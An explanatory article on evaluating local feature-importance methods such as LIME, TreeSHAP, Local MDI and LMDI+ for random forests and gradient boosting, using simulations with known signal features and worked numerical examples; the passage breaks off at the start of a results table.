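# Testing local feature-importance explanations on synthetic data with known signal features

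## Local feature importance, tree ensembles and synthetic data

Local feature importance scores measure how much each input feature of a machine-learning model mattered to one prediction. Researchers also call these scores feature attributions. The features are the columns of a data table, such as a patient's age or temperature, and each row is a case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a model that predicts flu for one patient. Sneezing and a headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no method can produce feature attributions without assumptions, for example about what it means for a feature to be absent.

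Global feature importance gives each feature a single score for the whole model, which can differ from the feature's importance for an individual prediction. A blood marker that is abnormal in one patient in a hundred may have a small global importance and still determine the prediction for that patient. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a globally important feature may also matter little for a particular prediction, so a global ranking cannot replace a local one when a doctor or a lender has to justify a decision about one person.

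Local feature-importance scores are hard to check. A lender can compare a predicted default with what the borrower later did, but no later event shows how much the borrower's income mattered to the prediction. Researchers have built artificial data in which they chose the features that drive the outcome. They check whether explanation methods rank those features highest, and whether the ranking stays the same when they rerun the procedure with different random numbers. Many of these tests apply the methods to tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees.

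### Decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting

A decision tree predicts an outcome by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, for example by checking whether income is above 30,000. Each comparison splits a group of training cases, called a node, into two child nodes. A node with no further split is a leaf, and the prediction for a case that reaches a leaf is the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf.

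The training algorithm grows the tree from the top. At each node it tries the available features and thresholds and keeps the split with the largest decrease in impurity, where impurity is a measure of how mixed the outcomes in a node are. For a numerical outcome, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025), in *Local MDI+*, write the impurity decrease of a split *s* at a node *v* as

$$\Delta(s)=\frac{1}{N(v)}\left[\sum_{i\in v}(y_i-\bar y_v)^2-\sum_{i\in v_L}(y_i-\bar y_{v_L})^2-\sum_{i\in v_R}(y_i-\bar y_{v_R})^2\right]$$

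where *N(v)* is the number of training cases in the node, *v<sub>L</sub>* and *v<sub>R</sub>* are its left and right children, and each *ȳ* is the mean outcome in the node named below it. Suppose a node holds six cases with outcomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 6. Their mean is 1 and their squared distances from it add up to 30. One feature offers a split into four zeros on the left and the pair 0 and 6 on the right. The left child then contributes nothing and the right child contributes 18, so the decrease is (30 − 18)/6 = 2. Another feature offers a split into three zeros and the trio 0, 0 and 6, with a decrease of only 1. The algorithm takes the first split. For yes-or-no outcomes the procedure is the same with another impurity measure, such as the Gini index or entropy.

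Mean decrease in impurity (MDI) combines these decreases into a global importance score. It adds up the decreases over all the splits that use a feature, weighting each by the share of training cases that reach the node, and averages the totals over the trees. MDI takes almost no computation, but it has known biases. Liang and colleagues point out that features with many distinct values get large decreases by chance, and that when several features carry the same information, the algorithm tends to pick one of them for an early split, which inflates that feature's score and deflates the others'.

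A single tree changes a lot when the training data change a little. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) reduced this variability by combining many trees, each grown with some randomness. For every tree, the algorithm draws a bootstrap sample (cases drawn from the training set with replacement), and at every node it considers only a random subset of the features. The forest averages the trees' predictions or takes their majority vote. Averaging helps most when the trees make different mistakes, and Breiman's upper bound on the forest's error rises in proportion to the correlation between trees. In their regression experiments, Liang and colleagues used forests of 100 trees, with a third of the features considered at each split and at least five cases in every leaf.

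Each bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the training cases. The tree grown on that sample is not trained on these "out-of-bag" cases, so they can serve as its test set.

The number of candidate features at each node also affects which features get credit. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) describe a masking effect in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*. If each split is chosen from several features, an informative feature that is always slightly worse than another may never enter a tree. With one random candidate per node, no feature is masked, but many splits then use uninformative features.

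Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. The first tree makes a rough prediction, each later tree is fitted to the errors that remain, and the final prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs. If the outcome for a case is 10 and the trees so far add up to 7, the next tree's target for that case is 3. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, generalised this procedure to several measures of error, for both numerical and categorical outcomes. In boosting, an early choice between two similar features affects every later tree, unlike in a random forest, where the trees grow independently.

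Tree ensembles are less clearly the "go-to" for tabular data than they used to be, though Liang and colleagues describe them that way. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models, including tabular foundation models, on 142 datasets. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables and then applied to a new one. They were competitive or better on datasets of up to 100,000 rows. Traditional tree-based and deep learning models still led on larger datasets and on grouped data, where the test cases come from groups absent from the training set, such as new hospitals. Simulations of explanation methods often have only a few hundred rows, where foundation models are strongest. At that size, explanations of trees are therefore worth testing more because many hospitals, courts and lenders already use trees than because of their accuracy.

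### Methods that score the features of one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near the case with a simple one. As Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, the algorithm makes many perturbed copies of the case, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a linear model with a small number of features to the weighted predictions. The coefficients of that linear model are the importance scores. LIME needs no access to the model's internals, so it works for forests as well as neural networks.

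The user must choose how quickly the weights fall off and how many features the linear model may keep, and both choices can change the ranking. The linear model may also fit poorly if the model being explained is highly nonlinear near the case. Because the perturbed copies are random, two runs on the same case can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines these sources of uncertainty and concludes that users should not overlook them.

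Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to predictions under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The players are the features. For any set *S* of features, let *v(S)* be the output to expect from the model when only the values of the features in *S* are known. With *M* features in total, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

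$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The bracket is the change in expected output when feature *i* becomes known after those in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. A Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature brings about, over all the orders in which one could reveal the features.

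Suppose a model outputs 1 if two features are both positive and 0 otherwise, and each feature is positive half the time, independently of the other. When both are positive, the expected output is 1/4 with neither feature known, 1/2 with one known and 1 with both known. The first feature revealed therefore adds 1/4 and the second adds 1/2. Each feature comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value is the average, 3/8. The two values sum to 3/4, which is the difference between the prediction of 1 and the starting expectation of 1/4. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with local accuracy that also give a missing feature zero and never lower a feature's score when the model changes to depend on it more.

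For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For other models, the amount of computation is a problem because each feature requires a comparison over 2<sup>*M*−1</sup> subsets, more than half a million for 20 features. Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose approximation by Lundberg and Lee, estimates the values by weighted regression on a limited number of subsets, filling in absent features with values from a sample of background cases.

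TreeSHAP avoids this sampling of subsets for tree models. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, computed *v(S)* from information already stored in the tree. If a node splits on a known feature, the calculation follows the branch that the case takes. If the feature is unknown, it averages both branches, weighted by how many training cases went down each. The algorithm does this for all subsets at once by tracking the proportion of subsets that reach each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, whereas that of the direct calculation grows exponentially with the number of features. The result is exact for the chosen definition of an absent feature, and TreeSHAP offers two such definitions.

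Local MDI instead uses changes in node impurity. Sutera and colleagues follow one case down its path in each tree. At each split, they subtract the impurity of the child that the case enters from the impurity of the node, and credit the difference to the feature used for the split. They add up these differences for each feature and average over the trees. The average of the local scores over all the training cases equals the global MDI.

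The six-case node from before has an impurity, measured as variance, of 5. The child with four zeros has impurity 0, and the child with 0 and 6 has impurity 9. The splitting feature therefore scores 5 − 0 = 5 for each case that goes left and 5 − 9 = −4 for each case that goes right. The average over the six cases is (4 × 5 − 2 × 4)/6 = 2, the same as the impurity decrease of the split. A score is negative when the case goes to a child with higher impurity than the parent node. According to Sutera and colleagues, the feature then increases the uncertainty about this case because it helps to predict others.

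Local MDI and TreeSHAP thus measure different things, and they can disagree even on a tree with one split. In the same example, the prediction starts at the overall mean of 1 and moves to 0 on the left or 3 on the right. TreeSHAP scores the feature −1 on the left and 2 on the right, while Local MDI scores it 5 and −4. Both methods are calculated correctly, but by absolute score the feature matters more on the right under TreeSHAP and more on the left under Local MDI. Liang and colleagues tested a newer method, Local MDI+ (LMDI+), against LIME, TreeSHAP and Local MDI. LMDI+ refits a regularised linear model on a tree's splits and the raw features.

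### Why real data have no answer key

A real dataset records the features and the outcome, but not the rule that connects them. If LIME ranks blood pressure highest for a patient and TreeSHAP ranks age highest, the hospital's records can't show which is right. Researchers can only check such rankings indirectly. Liang and colleagues, for instance, kept only the top-ranked features of each case, replaced the rest with their averages, retrained a forest on the altered data and measured how well it predicted. This tests whether the selected features are predictive, but a feature can be predictive just because it is correlated with the true cause.

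In a simulation, the experimenter knows the rule that links the features to the outcome, because they write down the data-generating process, a procedure that produces the features and then computes the outcome from them. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) gives two more reasons to use synthetic data. The experimenter can vary one property at a time, such as the correlation between features, and see how the explanations respond. They can also compute exact values for quantities such as the expected output given some of the features, because the distribution of the features is known. Real data allow only an approximation of these quantities, which may be poor.

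A signal feature is one that enters the formula for the outcome. Every other feature is a noise feature, though it can still be correlated with a signal feature. One simulation by Liang and colleagues has 100 features, of which the first 50 are correlated with one another and only the first six enter the formula. That leaves 44 noise features that are correlated with the signal features and 50 that are unrelated to them.

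Liang and colleagues also took feature columns from real datasets, kept their correlations, and generated only the outcome with a formula. Their simplest formula adds up five randomly chosen columns. Another includes products of pairs of features, and a third includes locally spiky sparse (LSS) terms, which are nonzero only when several features each pass a threshold. This design keeps some of the messiness of real data, but the experimenter still has to guess what a realistic formula looks like.

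To the result of the formula the experimenter adds random noise. The proportion of variance explained (PVE) is the share of the outcome's variance that comes from the signal:

$$\text{PVE}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

where *Y* is the outcome and *X* stands for the features. Suppose the signal is the sum of five independent features, each with variance 1, so that its variance is 5. A PVE of 0.8 then requires noise with variance 1.25, and a PVE of 0.1 requires noise with variance 45. At 0.1 even a perfect model could account for only a tenth of the variation in new outcomes. Liang and colleagues used values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, with samples of 300, 500 and 1,000 cases. For yes-or-no outcomes they made the task harder by flipping up to 15% of the labels.

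### Scoring one case: an example with five features

Suppose the outcome is the sum of features A and B plus random noise, while C, D and E play no part in it. A researcher trains a forest on the simulated data and runs an explanation method on one test case, with these results:

| Feature | Role | Importance score | Size of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | signal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | signal | −0.20 | 0.20 |
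| C | noise | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | noise | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E | noise | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The usual measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the share of signal-noise pairs in which the signal feature has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Two signal features and three noise features make six pairs. By the size of the scores, A ranks above C, D and E, and B ranks above D and E but below C. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would score 1.

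B has a negative score because its value lowered this prediction, which doesn't make B unimportant. If the researcher used the signed scores, B would rank below all three noise features and the AUROC would drop to 3/6, no better than chance. Dropping the sign is clearly justified for Shapley values, but less clearly for Local MDI, where a negative score means that the split made the case harder to predict.

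The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a signal feature that scores slightly above a noise feature counts as much as one that scores far above it. The AUROC can also make a ranking look better than its top features suggest. In the example, the two highest-ranked features are A and C, one of which is noise. Each misordered pair affects the AUROC less when there are more features, because there are more pairs. A dataset with 81 columns, five of them signal features, has 380 pairs of signal and noise features. Liang and colleagues compute the AUROC separately for each test case and report averages over 30 simulation runs.

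### Where randomness enters

Repeating a simulation changes its result, because chance enters at five points:

1. Drawing the data. The noise in the outcome is different every time, and so are the features when they too are artificial.
2. Choosing the signal features. If the experimenter picks them at random from the columns of a real dataset, some picks have close lookalikes among the noise features and are harder to find.
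3. Splitting the data into training cases and test cases.
4. Training the model. A random forest needs random numbers for its bootstrap samples and for the candidate features at each split. Gradient boosting may use them to subsample the data and to break ties between equally good splits.
5. Running the explainer. LIME draws new perturbed copies, and Kernel SHAP may draw a new set of background cases.

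A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed reproduces the same sequence of draws. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, distinguish between a model seed, which fixes how the model is trained, and an explainer seed, which fixes the sampling of background cases while the model stays the same. In one of their examples, changing only the explainer seed produced two top-three lists with no feature in common for the same neural network and the same loan applicant. One list contained credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the other contained savings, checking account status and credit history.

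Default TreeSHAP has no such sampling step, so it returns the same scores every time on a fixed forest. Retraining the forest can still change the scores, so it matters which seed a study varied. Liang and colleagues, for example, trained five forests with different model seeds on each dataset and compared the resulting rankings, which tests the model and the explainer together.

### Three views on what to measure

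Researchers disagree about what a test of this kind should measure. Liang and colleagues hold that trustworthy explanations should reflect the process that generated the data, so they score a method by whether it ranks the signal features first. A second view is that an explanation should be accurate about the model, including its mistakes, so a test should compare the explanation with what the fitted model does with its inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responded to, whereas a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares more about the biology than about any particular model. Chen and colleagues assume in both cases that there is one model to explain, but Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution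 Impossibility*, question whether one model is enough. They study global importance and argue that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), a ranking from one model can be little better than a coin flip. They think researchers should examine how rankings vary across many retrained models.

These positions can lead to opposite judgments of the same scores. Suppose a signal feature and a noise feature are nearly identical, and the forest splits almost entirely on the noise feature. A method that ranks the noise feature first is wrong if judged against the data but right if judged against the forest. If a new model seed would reverse which feature the forest splits on more, then on the third view the method should report a tie.

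## The view that explanations should recover the features that generated the data

Researchers who judge an explanation by the data-generating process usually want to use it for science. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of medical researchers who want to predict the risk of a disease and find the genes that drive it, because those genes are candidates for new therapies. If the explanation method ranks an irrelevant gene first, a laboratory may spend a year on the wrong target, even if the model did use that gene.

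Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) make the philosophical case for this position in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*. They distinguish two reasons for analysing a model. An auditor is sceptical of the model and examines the model itself, for example to find bugs or check it against legal norms. A scientist wants to use the model to learn about something else, and can only do so after enough auditing to trust it. They think many controversies about explanation methods arise because people don't say which goal a method serves.

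Their running example is a researcher who studies school grades in Portugal. A simple regression of mathematics grades on Portuguese grades has a slope of 0.77, which she can read directly as the strength of the association. A neural network with all the available features reduces the mean squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single weight in the network corresponds to anything about the students. Much the same is true of a threshold in one of a random forest's hundred trees. The researcher therefore has to treat the model as a whole and use its predictions to learn about the relationship between the features and the outcome.

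Freiesleben and colleagues connect the model to the world through the optimal predictor, the function with the smallest expected error. For squared error this is the average outcome among cases with the same features:

$$m(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$$

A well-trained model approximates *m*, so a scientist can learn from the model whatever she could have learned from *m*, up to some error. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term model error for the difference between the result a method gives for the fitted model and the result it would give for *m*. In the school example, confidence intervals for the expected mathematics grade are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range. Most of this uncertainty is model error, so an accurate description of the network can still be wrong about the students.

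In a simulation, the experimenter knows *m* because it is the formula for the outcome before noise is added. The signal features are its inputs. A method that ranks them first has identified the features a perfect model would use, even if it worked from an imperfect one. This is a strong reason to use the data target for scientific work, and it explains why a scientist might accept a method that departs from the fitted model.

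The argument is limited because explanations may not show which features drive an outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that, without further assumptions, explanations of predictive models reveal only associations. Some genes become more active because a patient is ill, which makes them excellent predictors but possibly useless drug targets. The simulations discussed here contain no features of this kind, because they always generate the outcome from the features. A method can therefore have a perfect AUROC in such a simulation and still rank a consequence of the disease first in a real dataset.

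### Predictability, computability and stability

The group led by Bin Yu, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, developed LMDI+ and defends the data target as part of a general framework for data analysis. *Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019) named the framework after its three principles: predictability, computability and stability (PCS).

Predictability is a check against reality. Before analysts interpret a model, they should find out how well it predicts cases that it has not seen, and discard it if it does badly. Yu and Kumbier write this screening step as

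$$\Lambda^*=\{\lambda\in\Lambda:\ \ell(h^{(\lambda)},x,y)<\tau\}$$

where Λ is the set of candidate models, ℓ is the prediction error of model *h*<sup>(λ)</sup> and τ is a threshold that the analyst has to justify. Only the models in Λ* go on to interpretation.

Computability originally meant that an analysis should be feasible with the available computers. Yu and Kumbier already noted that cheap computing also lets researchers simulate a process with known inputs and see how their methods behave. A recent statement of the framework, *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025), counts simulations inspired by real data as part of computability.

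Stability means that a conclusion should hold under reasonable changes to the analysis. Rewolinski and Yu list changes such as cleaning the data differently, using a random forest instead of gradient boosting, and explaining the model with a different measure of feature importance. They trace the framework to the replication crisis of the early 2010s, when the biotech companies Amgen and Bayer could replicate only 11% to 25% of major findings in preclinical cancer research.

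Rewolinski and Yu want analysts to combine approaches that have passed a reality check, as a sick person would combine the opinions of good doctors. So if LIME, TreeSHAP and LMDI+ produce three different rankings for the same patient, the analyst should check the methods before applying the stability principle, which seems to suggest trusting only the features that all three rank highly. Prediction on new cases can screen out a bad model, but not so easily a bad explanation method. A simulation can screen out bad explanation methods because its signal features are known. If a method often ranks noise above signal in the simulation, analysts shouldn't count its rankings when the signal features are unknown.

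In their framework, Yu and Kumbier write "model distribution" instead of "true distribution" because a probability model is usually a mental construct that analysts have to justify from knowledge of the subject. A simulation formula is the same kind of construct and needs the same justification. Yu and Kumbier recommend combining simulations with evidence from real data, and Liang and colleagues follow this advice in their study of LMDI+, where they test the recovery of signal features in simulations, check on real data whether the top-ranked features are predictive, and separately measure how much rankings change with the model seed.

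### How LMDI+ computes its scores

LMDI+ starts from the fact that a decision tree is also a linear regression on columns made from its splits. For a split *s* that divides node *v* into a left child *v<sub>L</sub>* and a right child *v<sub>R</sub>*, the value in the column for a case *x* is

$$\psi(x;s)=\frac{N(v_R)\,\mathbf{1}\{x\in v_L\}-N(v_L)\,\mathbf{1}\{x\in v_R\}}{\sqrt{N(v_L)\,N(v_R)}}$$

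where *N* counts the training cases in a node and the indicator **1**{·} is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. The column has one value for cases that go left, another for cases that go right, and zero for cases that never reach the node.

In the earlier example, the node has outcomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 6, and the split puts four zeros on the left and the pair 0 and 6 on the right. The column is 2/√8, or about 0.71, for the four cases on the left and −4/√8, or about −1.41, for the two on the right. Ordinary least squares on this one column gives an intercept of 1 and a coefficient of about −1.41. The fitted values are 1 − 1 = 0 on the left and 1 + 2 = 3 on the right, which are the averages in the two leaves. Klusowski and Tian proved that this equivalence holds for trees of any size.

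Agarwal and colleagues used the equivalence to prove that a feature's MDI in one tree, divided by the variance of the outcome, equals the *R*² of a regression on only the columns that come from splits on that feature. *R*² is the share of the outcome's variance that the fitted values account for. In the example, the impurity decrease is 2 and the variance is 5, which gives 0.4. The regression leaves a squared error of 18 out of 30, so its *R*² is 1 − 18/30, which is also 0.4.

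Seen as a regression, the tree has some weaknesses. MDI measures the fit on the same cases the algorithm used to choose the splits, so a lucky split on a noise feature looks like a real one. The regression has no penalty on large coefficients. Its columns are step functions, which represent smooth relationships poorly. If the outcome rises in a straight line with a feature, a tree with four leaves can only approximate the line with four steps, whereas a linear term fits it with one coefficient.

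Agarwal and colleagues corrected these weaknesses in a global importance measure called MDI+, and LMDI+ does the same for individual cases. It works as follows:

1. Grow a random forest in the usual way. For each tree, compute the split columns for all the training cases, including the out-of-bag cases.
2. For every feature that the tree splits on, add the raw feature as another column.
3. Fit a regularised linear model of the outcome on all these columns, or a regularised logistic regression if the outcome is yes or no.
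4. For the case to be explained, multiply each column's value by its coefficient, and add up the products that belong to the same feature.
5. Average the results over the trees and rank the features by absolute value.

For feature *k* in one tree, the score in step 4 is

$$\text{LMDI+}_k(x)=\sum_{s\in S^{(k)}}\hat\beta_s\,\psi(x;s)+\hat\beta_k\,x_k$$

where *S*<sup>(*k*)</sup> is the set of splits on feature *k*, each *β̂<sub>s</sub>* is the refitted coefficient of a split column, and *β̂<sub>k</sub>* is that of the raw feature. A feature that the tree never splits on scores zero.

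Without the raw feature, the out-of-bag cases and the penalty, the score in the six-case example would be −1 on the left and 2 on the right. TreeSHAP gives the same two numbers for this tree, so the methods differ in this simple case only because of the refit.

The penalty shrinks coefficients that the data support only weakly. With a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the square of the coefficient, the coefficient in the example becomes −8.49/(6 + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting λ = 6 halves the coefficient and shrinks the scores to −0.5 and 1. Liang and colleagues use an elastic net, which combines the ridge penalty with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. This second penalty can set a coefficient to exactly zero, which removes the split from the model. They choose the penalty settings by cross-validation, fitting the model on two thirds of the cases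 and testing it on the rest, in rotation.

The out-of-bag cases help in a similar way. Suppose a split on a noise feature happens to separate high from low outcomes in the bootstrap sample. The cases outside that sample did not influence the choice of split, so they are unlikely to show the same separation. Including them in the refit therefore reduces the split's coefficient.

In the original regression, the columns that belong to different features are uncorrelated on the training sample, so each feature's contribution is separate from the others. Raw features can be correlated, which makes it hard to divide an effect among their coefficients. This is another reason the refit needs a penalty. The score also depends on where a raw feature has its zero, because the formula above multiplies the coefficient by the feature's value, while a Shapley value for a linear model multiplies it by the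 value's difference from the average. A house of exactly average size could therefore get a large score for size unless the analyst first subtracts the average from the column.

LMDI+ uses the training outcomes a second time, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to describe the original forest. For someone who wants to learn about the data, refitting helps if it brings the model closer to *m*, and there is some evidence that it does. Agarwal and colleagues compared forests with refitted forests at predicting how cancer cells respond to 24 drugs. Among the 18 drugs for which the forest had an *R*² above 0.1, refitting improved the *R*² for 17, and the average gain was 4.4%. They used a ridge penalty, so the result supports the general approach but doesn't transfer exactly to the elastic net in LMDI+.

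LMDI+ is also fast enough to use. Liang and colleagues found that it took about 0.045 seconds per case on a dataset with 81 features and forests with at least five cases per leaf, compared with 0.009 for TreeSHAP and 0.235 for LIME.

### The signal-recovery simulations

Scoring an importance measure by how well it separates signal from noise predates LMDI+. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) introduced MDI-oob, which evaluates MDI on out-of-bag cases. On simulated data and a genomic dataset, its area under the curve was often 5% to 10% higher than that of other measures. Agarwal and colleagues evaluated MDI+ in the same way. These studies ranked features once for the whole dataset, whereas Liang and colleagues rank them for every test case and score each ranking.

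Liang and colleagues began with the feature columns of twelve public benchmark datasets. Six have a numerical outcome and from 15 features (house sales in Miami) to 81 (superconducting materials). The other six have a yes-or-no outcome and from 16 to 57 features. They removed duplicate columns from a dataset on the geographic origin of music, and dropped features from a dataset on ozone until no pair had a correlation above 0.95. This makes the division into signal and noise features more meaningful, because it would be arbitrary to call one of two identical columns signal and the other noise. But it also removes some of the hardest cases a scientist would meet.

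In every run they picked the signal features at random from the columns and generated a new outcome. They used three kinds of formula, which Agarwal and colleagues had also used in their simulations of MDI+. If *f(X)* stands for the outcome before the noise, the formulas are:

$$\text{Linear:}\quad f(X)=X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4+X_5$$

$$\text{Interaction:}\quad f(X)=\sum_{m=1}^{3}\bigl(U_m+U_mV_m\bigr)$$

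$$\text{Linear + LSS:}\quad f(X)=\sum_{m=1}^{3}\bigl(U_m+\mathbf{1}\{U_m>0\text{ and }V_m>0\}\bigr)$$

The letters on the right stand for the randomly chosen columns. The linear formula has five signal features, and the other two have six, arranged in three pairs of a *U* and a *V*. If the first pair has the values 2 and 1, it contributes 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 under the interaction formula and 2 + 1 = 3 under linear + LSS. If the second value changes to −1, the contributions fall to 0 and 2. In both formulas the second member of each pair has an effect only in combination with the first, which makes it harder to find. Agarwal and colleagues chose the LSS terms because they resemble the switch-like interactions in biological processes. The answer key marks all the chosen columns as signal in every case, even when a term is switched off.

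Liang and colleagues then added noise so that the PVE was between 0.1 and 0.8. The lower values are realistic for biology. In genomics, where the PVE is often called heritability, Agarwal and colleagues cite estimates between 0.05 and 0.4.

For yes-or-no outcomes the result of the formula, *f(X)*, passes through the logistic function to give a probability:

$$P(Y=1\mid X)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f(X)}}$$

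A case with *f(X)* = 2 has a probability of 0.88. Flipping a share *q* of the labels at random changes a probability *p* to *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*. At 15%, the highest level Liang and colleagues used, the probability for this case drops to 0.77. The signal features stay the same, but the evidence for them gets weaker. Even with no flipped labels, the outcome is partly random because it is drawn from a probability.

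They trained random forests on samples of 300 to 1,000 cases, using the settings described earlier when the outcome was numerical. For yes-or-no outcomes, they allowed leaves to hold a single case and limited the number of features considered at each split to the square root of the total. They ranked the features of every test case with LMDI+, LIME, TreeSHAP and Local MDI, and averaged the AUROC over the test cases and 30 runs.

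LMDI+ separated signal from noise better than the other methods for the linear and linear + LSS formulas, and for the yes-or-no versions of all three formulas. It kept this lead across sample sizes and noise levels, with similar trends across datasets. The result is weaker for the interaction formula with a numerical outcome, where Liang and colleagues describe LMDI+ as "competitive", with a clear advantage only at low PVE. In their introduction, they describe its performance as consistently state of the art, which is a little stronger than the detailed results in the appendix support.

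A plausible explanation for the weaker result is that the refit adds a raw column for each feature but none for the product of two features, so LMDI+ has to build the product from splits, just as the forest does. The linear formula is a sum of exactly the columns that LMDI+ adds, which makes LMDI+'s success with that formula less surprising. When the noise is heavy, the penalty and the out-of-bag cases can still help with any formula, because they guard against splits that look good by chance. When the PVE is 0.8, the forest has probably learned the products fairly well, so the refit has less to correct.

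How much this matters depends on the field. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern for MDI+, which often beat its closest competitor by more than 10% in AUROC and had its largest lead at low PVE. Geneticists work in that range, so they have good reason to prefer these methods. A random forest may predict the outcome almost perfectly from a robot's sensor data, so an engineer with such data has less reason to expect an improvement if the features interact. All these simulations use random forests, so they don't directly test how well LMDI+ recovers signal features from gradient boosting.

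### Signal features among correlated ones

In a second kind of simulation, the signal features have many correlated neighbours. Agarwal and colleagues first ran it for global importance, with 250 cases and the 100 features described earlier: six signal features, 44 correlated noise features and 50 independent ones. The outcome follows the linear + LSS formula. They varied the correlation within the first 50 features over six values from 0.5 to 0.99, with 50 runs for each setting. They report the average rank of the features in each group instead of an AUROC.

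At a PVE of 0.4, every method ranked the signal features above the independent noise, though MDI and TreeSHAP (averaged over cases to give a global score) did so only by a small margin. At a PVE of 0.1, when the correlation was high, MDI and TreeSHAP ranked the independent noise above the signal features, and even above the noise features correlated with the signal. MDI+, MDI-oob and mean decrease in accuracy (MDA) still ranked the signal features highest. MDA shuffles the values of one feature among the out-of-bag cases and measures how much accuracy the forest loses.

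Liang and colleagues applied the same design to local scores, with 250 cases, 50 runs, correlations from 0.5 to 0.99 and a PVE of 0.1. They report that LMDI+ remained the best at identifying signal features as the correlation varied. Because they used only the low PVE, their experiment covers the conditions in which TreeSHAP had failed in the earlier study. That study's results at a PVE of 0.4 suggest that the difference between the methods would be smaller with a moderate signal.

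Features with no connection to the outcome can come first, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to competition for splits. The signal features and the features correlated with them offer nearly the same splits and have to share them, so independent noise features get a larger share of all splits as the correlation rises. Chance adds to the effect. A node deep in a tree contains few cases and often no detectable signal, so the algorithm picks whichever feature happens to fit best. Fifty independent noise features each have a separate chance to fit well by luck, but fifty nearly identical features have little more than one chance between them. If those fifty were exact copies, the algorithm would pick one of them at only about one such node in 51.

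Each lucky split on a noise feature adds to that feature's MDI, and TreeSHAP also credits the feature with the resulting change in the prediction. In this experiment, both methods used the training cases, on which lucky splits look useful. MDI+, MDI-oob and MDA all include cases that were not used to choose the splits. Agarwal and colleagues also compared MDI+ with and without this separation of cases, and the results support their explanation.

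The failure is serious for a scientist because the independent features carry no information about the outcome. Confusing a signal feature with a neighbour at a correlation of 0.99 is easier to excuse, because 250 cases with a PVE of 0.1 may not contain enough information to tell the two apart. Comparing the signal features with the independent noise is therefore a fairer test than the full ranking.

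TreeSHAP did better in a test of MDI's bias towards features with many distinct values. Agarwal and colleagues simulated five features, of which only the first, a yes-or-no variable, affected the outcome. The other four had from four to infinitely many possible values. With a PVE of 0.1 and samples of 50 to 1,000 cases, only MDI failed to identify the signal feature. TreeSHAP didn't show this bias in the test, despite its problem with correlated features.

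### Masking and retraining on real data

Simulations depend on the formulas researchers choose, so Liang and colleagues also used the twelve datasets with their real outcomes. They replaced the lower-ranked features of each case with averages and retrained the forest. A better ranking should preserve more of the information the forest needs. They used at most 2,000 cases per dataset because LIME was too slow for more, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

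LMDI+ ranked first on most datasets. Its average rank among the four methods was 1.25 when each case kept 10% of its features and 1.17 at 20% (1 would mean first place on every dataset). It improved the accuracy of the retrained forests by an average of 10% over the baselines. Liang and colleagues repeated the test with gradient boosting, to which Local MDI doesn't apply. Among the three remaining methods, LMDI+ had an average rank of 1.08 at both levels, while LIME and TreeSHAP averaged between 2.25 and 2.67. This is the main evidence that LMDI+ selects useful features for boosting.

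They also removed the components of LMDI+ one at a time, and found that only the out-of-bag cases improved the average rank at both the 10% and 20% levels. At the 10% level, a version without out-of-bag cases, raw features or the regularised refit had an average rank of 2.50. Adding the out-of-bag cases improved it to 1.67, adding the raw features made no further difference, and adding the regularised refit improved it to 1.25. At the 20% level, the out-of-bag cases improved the rank from 2.00 to 1.83, the raw features improved it to 1.17, and the regularised refit made no further difference.

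On six of the datasets, Liang and colleagues ran the test again with all the available cases and without LIME. When each case kept a tenth of its features, the retrained forests performed as follows:

| Dataset | Measure | LMDI+ | TreeSHAP | Local MDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
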